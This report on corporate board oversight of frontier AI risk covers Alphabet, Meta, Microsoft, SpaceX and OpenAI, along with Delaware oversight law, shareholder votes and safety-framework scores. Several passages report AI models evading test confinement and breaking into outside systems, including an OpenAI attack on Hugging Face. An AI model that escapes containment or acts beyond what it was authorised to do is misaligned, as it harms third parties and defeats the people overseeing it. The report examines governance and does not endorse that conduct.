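Alphabet's full board keeps responsibility for AI. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the directors tell shareholders that AI strategy is "regularly and extensively covered at full Board meetings". The full board met eight times in 2025. The directors don't specify how much of that time they spent on safety, and AI strategy would also cover decisions such as how many chips to buy. In a letter in Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the board similarly wrote that regular reports from a committee and senior management kept directors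 "deeply involved".

In October 2025 Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee. Its charter, published on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page, requires members to meet at least four times a year and help oversee the company's "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". The charter doesn't mention AI, catastrophic risk or capability forecasts, and it excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly. Alphabet's directors say that the full board oversees AI risk, so on a strict reading the committee could have no responsibility for it. But the directors also say that the committee helps with AI risks "as needed". On either reading, the charter doesn't make any director responsible for regularly asking what the next Gemini model might be able to do.

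The committee also adds less than its name suggests, because its members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, are the same three people who make up the Audit Committee. The Audit Committee met thirteen times in 2025, and its main responsibility is financial reporting, according to Alphabet's *Audit Committee* charter. Ferguson chairs both committees, and Washington also chairs the pay committee while working as a senior executive at Salesforce.

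Alphabet's directors claim "unparalleled technical and scientific depth", with some justification. John Hennessy, the chair, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering and biochemistry at Caltech, could probably question a claim about biological weapons better than almost any other director of an AI company. But both handle nominations, and neither sits on the risk committee. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on an executive committee that did not meet in 2025. Chávez has a Stanford doctorate in medical computing but has spent most of his career in finance.

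Any director may attend any committee's meetings, so Arnold could attend the risk committee's discussion of a biology test if someone told her about it. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* ask directors to spend the time needed to understand the company's "business and financial strategies and challenges", which a director could do without reading a safety evaluation.

The committee is better equipped to check claims than to judge them. It can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with access to all of Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire advisers at the company's expense without asking management. It could send its own specialists to examine an unreleased model. But unlike OpenAI's SSC, it has no power under its charter to stop a release, so it would have to take its findings to the full board.

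### From a DeepMind test to a director

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, tests its models under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets capability thresholds, along with lower "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. The February 2025 version required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response when a Google model reached an alert threshold.

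The framework's examples were all management bodies, although the phrase sounds as if it means the board of directors. They were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg led; DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired; and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, which Alphabet's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, co-chairs. Walker also oversees the AI policy teams and serves as the company's secretary.

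If DeepMind's testers found that a new model gave substantial help with making a pathogen, they would take the result to one of DeepMind's councils. That council could pass it to Google's council, and Walker or a colleague could then take it to the risk committee. The framework joined the three councils with "and/or", so DeepMind's own council could approve the response without sending it further. The first director to hear would probably be Pichai, who runs the company. An outside director would hear at the third or fourth step, after the finding had been handled only by people who work for management.

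Managers with authority over risk and compliance can reach the committee more quickly, because they may speak to its members at any time. But the committee receives management's reports only "as necessary or appropriate", and the charter sets no deadline for them. If the members met four times a year at even intervals, a finding made just after one meeting would wait three months for the next. Alphabet also assesses risk across the company, but only once a year, which is slow for a company that releases several models a year.

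Alphabet's directors mention one other link to the board, writing that Google manages AI risks under internal committees "that include members of Google's senior management and our Board". This could mean that outside directors take part in safety reviews, which would be a strength, but the description would also fit if Pichai were the only director on any of the committees.

Disclosures in 2026 revealed that a Gemini model and a Meta model had entered outside companies' systems during tests, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic had. To count as informed, directors would have needed to hear about the incidents before the public did, and early enough to ask whether similar tests were still running. Alphabet's charter did not guarantee this, because it left management to decide whether a report was "necessary or appropriate", and a manager who considered the incident a minor fault in a test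 would have had no obvious reason to report it. At Meta, the committee concerned with compliance and the one concerned with business strategy could both miss such an incident.

### Meta's two committees

Meta's board reorganised its committees in 2025. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes an audit and privacy committee, which oversees the accounts, privacy and compliance and is the main overseer of how Meta uses data for AI. It also describes a risk and strategy committee, which oversees "core strategic business risks and opportunities". This committee seems the more natural place to discuss a dangerous model, but its description is about business risk, and a model that endangers the public may not threaten the business.

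Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote to shareholders about the board's work over the previous year. He mentioned the company's aim of developing "personal superintelligence" and said that the directors had overseen investment in talent, frontier models and infrastructure. He gave a separate paragraph to the safety of young users and abuse of Meta's platforms, but none to the safety of frontier models. The directors may well have discussed it, since a one-page letter leaves out a lot, but the AI work Kimmitt chose to highlight was on spending and strategy.

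None of Meta's twelve directors is an AI researcher, judging by the occupations the company lists. Several have built software companies, including Patrick Collison of Stripe and Andrew Houston of Dropbox. Dana White runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, is both chairman and chief executive, so he has the most to gain from a new model and also leads the board that would have to question it.

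### Microsoft's reliance on two managements

Microsoft's board has assigned responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Shareholders who wanted Alphabet to do something similar cited Microsoft as an example. Naming a committee at least lets employees and outside testers know which directors to contact. But the committee also handles climate, human rights and public policy, and "responsible AI" usually covers fairness and privacy as well as catastrophic misuse.

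Microsoft's framework for frontier models, published in February 2025, gave the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates. Staff had to show them the results of capability tests run before and after adding safeguards, and argue that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The framework also made this process subject to internal audit and board oversight. This provision is useful, but it would be much more useful if the auditors could repeat a test instead of only confirming that someone had completed the paperwork.

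Much of the AI that Microsoft sells comes from OpenAI, so Microsoft's directors rely on safety claims from OpenAI's management as well as their own. They can check Microsoft's staff more easily than OpenAI's. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without a review by the joint safety board that was supposed to review OpenAI's models.

Microsoft also builds its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, then in charge of its AI division, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company would not continue developing a system that could run away from it. Suleyman is a manager, not a director, and he didn't specify what evidence would make Microsoft stop. To hold management to his promise, the directors need that evidence to be defined in advance.

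### What a controlling founder does to a refusal

Meta's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, which carried about 66% of the votes present at the May 2026 annual meeting, according to the share counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

Meta's board could still refuse to release a model. Zuckerberg has one of its twelve votes, and Meta considers the other eleven directors independent. But every director comes up for election each year, and he decides the result. If the directors blocked a model he wanted to release, he could replace them by the next annual meeting. Their refusal would work only if he accepted it or if the delay reduced the danger enough.

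Zuckerberg's votes can also keep a director whom other shareholders reject. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, received about 83% of the votes cast in May. If all the Class B shares were voted for him, only about 44% of the other votes were. The filing doesn't explain why the rest withheld their support, and the reason may have nothing to do with AI. Whatever the reason, an outside director at Meta needs only Zuckerberg's support to keep the seat.

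Meta's directors say founder control lets them concentrate on the long term, and Alphabet's directors give a similar reason. A founder who thought a model was dangerous could hold it back for a year and lose billions in sales without worrying that investors would remove him. That would avoid the "amoral drift" that legal scholars expect at companies whose directors fear their shareholders. But the same votes protect him if he releases the model too early. The outside directors can advise him, and their strongest threat might be to resign in public.

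Alphabet differs slightly because two founders share control. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so together they hold a 52.7% majority, but neither has one alone. If they disagreed about a dangerous model, the other shareholders would decide who sat on the board. As long as they agree, an outside director's seat is no more secure at Alphabet than at Meta.

Musk founded SpaceX, runs it and controls most of its votes. The company's prospectus warned investors about Grok's riskier modes, but that warning does not let directors switch them off against his wishes. Stock exchange rules require even a founder-controlled company to have an independent audit committee, but they do not require the committee to examine AI models. xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation when SpaceX took it over. It had given up that status in 2024, as CNBC reported the following year.

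### What some of the directors believe

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has been on Meta's board since 2008, has published stronger views on AI risk than almost any other director of these companies. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own. But he accepted that criminals and hostile states would misuse it. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and named "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he opposed.

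Andreessen has some reason to worry about delay, since releasing a useful medical model a year late could also lead to deaths. But the break-ins of 2026 undermined his argument about goals. They happened during tests in which models pursued tasks by means that nobody had authorised, and whether the models were alive made no difference. He also has a financial interest, because his firm invests heavily in AI companies. In 2025 the firm helped fund a political group that opposes strict regulation of AI.

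A director with his views could still ask good questions about hacking or biological weapons, but he would presumably put the risk of loss of control near zero. If Meta's board combined its forecasts by taking the geometric mean of odds, one estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the other eleven directors estimated.

The chief executives on these boards sound more worried. Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk of catastrophe was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he expected people to work together to prevent it as the danger grew. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and would raise new safety concerns. Musk said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%, which is at least as high as the levels Altman has called unacceptable.

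Reid Hoffman, an investor and former OpenAI board member, has been a director of Microsoft since 2017. He argued in his book *Superagency* (2025) that developers learn to make AI safe largely by releasing it and correcting what goes wrong. This approach works well when developers can reverse the errors, but it is a poor guide to a release that could help someone start a pandemic.

The outside directors who would have to challenge the companies' leaders have mostly said little in public. SpaceX is the most unusual case because its chief executive, whom the directors cannot overrule, has himself been warning them for years about the risk of human extinction from AI.

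### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals on the ballot at the annual meeting. Most are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. The boards of Alphabet and Meta opposed every shareholder proposal in 2026, and all of them failed.

The proposal most directly about board oversight came from the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It asked Alphabet to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of AI, including risks to human rights. The group complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025. Alphabet's directors replied that the whole board already oversaw AI and that broad charters let the committees stay "nimble and flexible".

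They were probably right that an audit committee is a poor place for AI oversight, since its members are busy with the accounts, but they could have offered a better place and didn't. The proposal probably didn't lead Alphabet to create its risk committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor, suggests that it did, because Alphabet created the committee and then cited it in reply. The proposal complained about changes Alphabet made in the month it created the committee, so the shareholders must have written it afterwards.

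Vancity Investment Management wanted Alphabet's board to commission a third-party assessment of what more the company could do about false information from its AI. The directors declined, citing more than 350 adversarial exercises by Google's own testers in 2025 and partnerships with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. This is more testing than most companies do, but the directors relied on tests arranged by the management they oversee instead of an assessor who would have worked for them.

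The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked both companies for yearly reports on the risks of using data improperly to train AI. According to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*, Meta's management answered that it already had extensive privacy reviews and public disclosures. A separate proposal asked Meta for a data protection assessment of its chatbots.

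Neither company publishes its results by class of share. Frerichs (2026), the Illinois state treasurer, urged Meta's shareholders to support a proposal that would have made it do so. An outsider can still estimate how other shareholders voted by assuming that all the Class B shares followed the board's advice and subtracting them:

| 2026 proposal | Support as counted | Estimated support without Class B shares |
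|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on AI data use | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| Meta: disclosure of votes by class of share | 20.1% | 64.6% |
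| Meta: end of the dual-class structure | 26.4% | 84.9% |

The Alphabet estimates, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, are upper limits on the other shareholders' support, because the method attributes to them the votes of any Class B holder who broke with the board. The paper nevertheless calls the method conservative. Subtracting only Page's and Brin's shares lowers support for the data report from 37.6% to about 31%, and for equal voting from 95.9% to about 79%.

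Even on the highest estimates, most outside shareholders voted against every AI proposal in the table. The founders' votes changed the results of proposals about who controls the company, but not of those about AI. Microsoft has no shares with ten votes each, and a similar proposal from the same group on AI data received about 36% of the vote there in December 2024, close to the estimates for the other two companies.

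Support has not grown much either. The data proposal received 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet in 2025. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI* records 0.46% for a proposal about political and religious bias in AI, apparently at the same meeting. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary* lists proposals on deepfakes and AI data, apparently from Meta's 2025 meeting. The board again opposed them all.

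None of the AI proposals on the 2026 ballots asked directors to oversee capability forecasts, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, so the votes are weak evidence of whether shareholders want boards to take those risks seriously. An investor could think a report on training data was a waste of money and still want a director to read the results of a biology test.

Founders' votes can also keep a subject off later ballots. Under the SEC's rules, a company may exclude a proposal for several years if it got less than 5% of the vote the first time or less than 15% the second. The founders' shares count toward these totals. Alphabet's AI oversight proposal got 3.7%, below the first limit, but would have been well above it without the Class B shares. The data proposal seems to have fallen below the second limit.

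SpaceX was still private when Alphabet and Meta held their 2026 meetings, so its public shareholders have not yet had a chance to submit proposals. Doing so may be harder at SpaceX than at those companies. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies accept proposals only from shareholders who own $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and who canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. If SpaceX adopts those limits, a shareholder who wanted its board to oversee Grok's dangers would have to canvass Musk to reach the 67% threshold.

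## Boeing, Blue Bell and the legal duty to monitor safety

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue the directors. If they think a board overlooked a serious danger, they usually claim that it breached its duty of oversight. Delaware's courts have worked out this duty in cases about health care, banking, ice cream and aircraft. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

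### What Caremark requires

Lawyers call these "Caremark claims" after Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million to settle charges that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the company's directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for getting information to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*.

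Directors can breach the duty by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it or its warnings. In both cases the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*.

The courts set this high standard partly because something always goes wrong in a large company, and a judge who knows the outcome can easily find a warning that someone missed. The standard is also high because a Delaware statute lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most do, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A stockholder who wants damages therefore usually has to prove one of those.

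The duty does little to penalise directors who cannot judge what they read, because breaching it requires bad faith. Suppose a director reads that a model has escaped from its test environment and does nothing because she sincerely but foolishly concludes that the escape is harmless. She has been careless, but she has not acted in bad faith, as she would have if she had realised the escape was dangerous and chosen not to ask about it.

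A stockholder who brings an oversight claim sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Directors normally decide whether their company sues, so she must first show that too many of them could not make that decision impartially. Most oversight claims fail at this stage, before she can question witnesses. But she can demand minutes and other board papers before suing, and these often determine whether the claim survives.

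### Blue Bell

In early 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries infected people with listeria, and three of them died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. A stockholder obtained the board's papers and sued. The facts below come from his complaint and those papers, and the courts had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour at that early stage of the case.

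Inspectors had reported problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings don't mention listeria. A manager did tell the directors in April about "a good report" from the state's environmental regulator, and in September that a sanitation audit had gone well.

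Blue Bell's board first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a limited recall. It left the response to management, and a month later passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and his staff.

Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for the subject at board meetings, and no rule that managers must pass safety reports to the directors. The directors answered that the company had sanitation manuals and outside audits, that government inspectors visited regularly, and that managers often briefed the board on operations. The lower court accepted this and dismissed the claim, reasoning that the stockholder's real complaint was that the monitoring had worked badly.

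Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote that Blue Bell's compliance with routine food regulations showed only what management was doing, since such rules are not typically aimed at the board. General briefings on operations were not enough either, because managers discuss operations at nearly every board meeting of every company. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had to at least try to set up a system for monitoring it.

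The court also had to decide whether the board could impartially consider suing Kruse. The lower court had found that directors holding seven of the fifteen votes could not, which was one vote short of the eight needed. The eighth vote belonged to W.J. Rankin, who had risen from administrative assistant to chief financial officer under the Kruse family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin had once voted against Kruse on whether the chief executive should also be chairman, but Strine thought that suing a friend was much harder than voting against him. By that reasoning, an AI company's outside director who owes her career to its founder may not count as impartial even if she has opposed him before.

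The case went back to the lower court, and the parties settled for $60 million in 2020. No court found that Blue Bell's directors had acted in bad faith.

### The two crashes of the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the case to proceed. She found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, as The D&O Diary (2021) reported.

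Before the first crash, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial and compliance risk. Managers told the board about safety when they chose to, often while discussing production, and there was no regular process for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors. Boeing argued that the Federal Aviation Administration supervised its aircraft closely, but this argument failed for the same reason as Blue Bell's argument about food inspectors.

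After the Lion Air crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. Newspapers then reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. The board first met more than three weeks after the crash, in an optional telephone call. In February 2019 the board postponed an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs, and the second aircraft crashed the next month.

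By then the directors had been warned. Zurn also thought that some of them had publicly exaggerated how closely they monitored safety, which suggested that they knew what they should have been doing. A court could draw the same inference about directors of AI companies who praise their own oversight in public if their minutes don't support the claim.

The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience, which did more to improve the board's ability to judge safety reports than the payment could.

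### The door plug

Boeing's board faced another oversight suit after a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX over Portland in January 2024. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair, then failed to replace them or record the removal. Zurn also heard this case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, and dismissed it on 13 August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

Boeing had greatly expanded its reporting to the board after the crashes, partly under agreements with the Justice Department and the aviation regulator. The plaintiffs, who included two Ohio pension funds, used those reports as evidence. They filled 95 pages of allegations with board reports, presentations and updates from three years, many of them about inexperienced workers, suppliers and poor quality control, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against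 Boeing*. Zurn replied that using the reports this way risked turning extensive reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The directors had also agreed to slow production to improve quality and safety.

She accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported. She thought the alleged red flags were at most "yellow flags" about operational problems that managers were already working on. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a plaintiff must now show that a red flag clearly signalled lawbreaking or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignored it, and that it was closely related to the harm that followed.

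The rule is sensible, because boards would ask for fewer reports if the mere existence of a report could be used against directors. But it also lets a board protect itself by receiving many reports, whether or not the directors understand them. The two Boeing cases provide good evidence on whether the directors were informed and whether they responded, but much less on whether they could judge a quality-control report or check it without management's help.

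Directors still have to respond in earnest. In January 2026 Chancellor Kathleen McCormick refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond to reports of sexual assault. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* warns that "nominal or superficial actions" may not be enough. The plaintiffs also claimed that the chief executive had committed a separate breach of loyalty by concealing credible reports. An AI company's chief executive who hid a failed safety test from the board could face a similar claim.

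### Whether the duty covers AI safety

The argument from Blue Bell applies well to Anthropic and OpenAI because nearly everything they sell depends on AI models, so a court would probably regard the safety of those models as mission critical. Whether a court would do so is less clear for Alphabet or Meta, which make most of their money from advertising. If a stockholder challenged Alphabet's board, the board's statement that it discusses AI strategy "regularly and extensively" at full meetings might not help much, because directors can discuss strategy without discussing safety, just as Blue Bell's briefings on operations left out listeria.

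The larger difficulty is that courts treat business risk differently from legal compliance. Citigroup lost billions on subprime mortgages, and in 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim against its directors, because deciding how much risk to take is their job. But directors have no discretion to break a clear law, as Mondaq notes. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety rules. If no law forbids an AI company from releasing a model that might help someone make a pathogen, its directors can say they weighed the danger and accepted it.

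California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, weakens that defence. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company chooses much of what its framework contains, but breaking a promise it has published there can be illegal.

Suppose a company's framework requires an outside test of any model that can find serious software flaws by itself. Managers release such a model without the test, and an employee tells the board. The directors could treat the missing test as a business matter if SB 53 did not exist, but under SB 53 the employee's message is a warning that the company is breaking the law. Directors who knowingly ignore it may be acting in bad faith. They could not defend themselves by arguing that a $1 million fine is cheaper than a month's delay,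 because Delaware law does not let directors choose to break the law for profit.

This route is limited because companies can write vague frameworks, and can change them if they publish the changes with reasons. A commitment to test models "as appropriate" is nearly impossible to break, unlike a commitment to test every model for three weeks. Anthropic's policy leaves many decisions to the judgement of its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, so a director would often struggle to tell whether those two had violated it. OpenAI's directors face their clearest legal risk over the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework.

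Damages also depend on harm to the company. If an AI accident cost the public $20 billion but the developer paid only $1 billion in claims, its stockholders could not recover the other $19 billion through an oversight suit. The duty would be useless after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the company or the courts.

### How a claim against OpenAI's directors might go

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing to a test case, although no court is known to have considered an oversight claim about it. A claim that the board had no reporting system would probably fail, because the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already existed and reviewed models. A stockholder would have a better chance if the SSC's papers showed that the committee had learned in May or June that agents were evading their confinement, and that it had knowingly let the tests continue.

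If staff never told the SSC, its members could truthfully say they did not know. The stockholder might reply that, as at Blue Bell, nobody had required staff to report such incidents. But the courts look for an absence of effort, and a committee that lacks one reporting rule has still made some effort. The missing rule would be a serious governance failure even if a judge found no breach.

OpenAI's directors have known about the danger since July, which puts them in a similar position to Boeing's directors after the Lion Air crash. OpenAI has since investigated the attack, let outsiders examine it and paused training more than once. Those steps would make bad faith hard to prove after another escape, even though it is unclear which ones the directors ordered.

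### Directors of a PBC and of a nonprofit

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe the same duty of oversight as directors of any other Delaware company. They must also weigh the public's interests, but the public cannot enforce this, because under Delaware's statute directors owe outsiders no duty based on an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by a Claude model could sue Anthropic, but could not sue its directors for weighing the public's interests badly.

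Only stockholders can bring that claim, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. Many funds could meet that threshold, but most employees and small investors couldn't. A judge would also uphold the directors' balance if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. The PBC form therefore lets directors put safety before profit but puts little legal pressure on them to do so.

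On safety matters, OpenAI's company directors may consider only the mission, so they could not justify ignoring a warning by pointing to the revenue a delay would cost. Fried and Reiter nevertheless argue that the PBC's duties do little to constrain the people in control, who may ignore investors on safety and put the mission ahead of profit on other matters. That freedom also protects directors who sincerely think a risky release serves the mission.

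The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders to sue its directors, so it is up to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to sue them. They can also enforce their 2025 agreements with OpenAI. They could act over a danger to the public without showing that OpenAI had lost money. But attorneys general answer to voters, have many other duties, and may prefer an agreement to a trial. To sue the directors, they would also need to find out what the directors knew, which they can do by subpoena.

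### What the new rules ask of boards

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. No American state is known to have done this for AI developers, but several newer rules affect what information directors receive and who must oversee risk.

| Rule | What it asks of directors or senior managers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Internal governance practices to carry out the safety framework; directors and officers receive employees' anonymous safety reports, and the company's responses, at least quarterly | Binding on large developers |
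| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework with internal governance practices, much as in California | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits, from 2028 | Binding |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Oversight of systemic risk by a board committee or another suitable independent body; named executives to manage and monitor the risk | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
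| White House accord of September 2026 | A board committee and an outside auditor | Voluntary |

SB 53's most useful provision for directors is in its whistleblower rules, which require large developers to let employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks report dangers internally and anonymously. Directors and officers must see the reports and the responses each quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. A similar rule at Blue Bell could have brought workers' complaints about dirty factories to the board. But if an employee files a report just after a quarterly summary, directors might not see it until the company has already released the model in question.

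New York's legislature originally wanted the RAISE Act to require developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Amendments then brought the act closer to California's law, which requires governance practices but does not specify a board committee. A company could satisfy that requirement with a committee of managers.

The EU Code is more specific. A company can meet the governance requirement by giving oversight to a board committee, such as its risk or audit committee, and making one executive responsible for monitoring the risk. That executive may not also run research or product development. This would help directors, because whoever reported a bad result would not be in charge of the launch it delayed. However, the Code also accepts "another suitable independent body", so Google might argue that one of DeepMind's safety councils qualifies. Meta declined to sign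 the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter.

Nobody can sue a company for breaking the White House accord, but the accord could indirectly affect directors' liability. If a board sets up the promised committee and the committee receives a clear warning of lawbreaking, Delaware law requires its members to respond, even though joining the accord was voluntary. Companies that create a committee to satisfy the White House will also more easily show that they have a reporting system, even if the committee rarely meets.

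### Suits and inquiries so far

The first oversight claims against AI developers' boards concern fairly ordinary legal risks. In November 2026 a stockholder sued on Alphabet's behalf in federal court in California, alleging that the board had ignored red flags about how Google trains its models. The suit alleges unlawful use of creative works, images and voiceprints, as well as misleading statements to the public, and claims that these practices have led to a "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

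The suit fits the courts' distinction well, because copyright and biometric privacy are matters of law rather than business judgement. The plaintiff will still have to show that directors knew the training was illegal or consciously avoided finding out. Lawsuits against the company are weak evidence of that, because courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work is lawful. Directors could also have honestly relied on lawyers who thought Google would win. A federal judge in California would normally apply Delaware's rules, because Alphabet is a Delaware company.

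California's suit against OpenAI and its Foundation is not an oversight claim, and neither is the advocacy groups' suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. The groups seek to block development of the companies' models. They cite executives' own warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

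A stockholder could try to use the executives' warnings against their boards. A remark that AI might end the world would probably not count as a red flag under the door plug decision, because it does not identify a particular illegal act or impending loss. A memo telling the board that managers had skipped a test required by the company's framework would be much stronger evidence, but the stockholder would have to find it in the board's papers.

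SpaceX's directors may be harder to sue. The company is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that stockholders must own before they sue on the company's behalf. If SpaceX has adopted that minimum, only very large investors could bring an oversight claim over Grok, and most of them would have little reason to antagonize Musk.

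## How a board can check what management tells it

Stockholders usually sue after the harm is done, so directors who want to test a safety claim before a release need their own way of checking it. Outsiders would expect a company's safety framework to describe one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

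The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it ignores, 50% on one it addresses with important gaps, and 100% only for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored each criterion first, and colleagues reviewed the results. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which had helped write the third-placed framework, that of the Emirati company G42.

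Anthropic scored highest with only 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were likely because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a developer that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. Most boards could therefore improve a lot by adopting other developers' commitments.

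The scores that matter most for checking management's claims are:

| Developer | Board committee overseeing risk | Oversight body besides the board | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |
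| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The South Korean internet company Naver also scored 90% on board oversight, and nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or below. OpenAI did well because its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and the board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic's policy gave the board reports but named no risk committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was the only oversight body outside a board to get substantial credit.

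Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, but the current policy doesn't mention the committee, so a new score for board oversight might not be much higher.

OpenAI's 90% score measures what the company wrote about the powers of its Safety and Security Committee. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after staff had noticed warning signs for weeks, and outsiders still don't know whether anyone had told the committee about those signs. The 0% score for internal audit was probably a better guide to what happened, because the committee could demand any report but had no audit team to tell it which ones to ask for.

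Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and risks), although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Their scoring also gives credit for a promise to hire auditors even if the auditors turn out to be incompetent. The scores can also be too low, because a company may do more than it writes down.

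### The AI Safety Index

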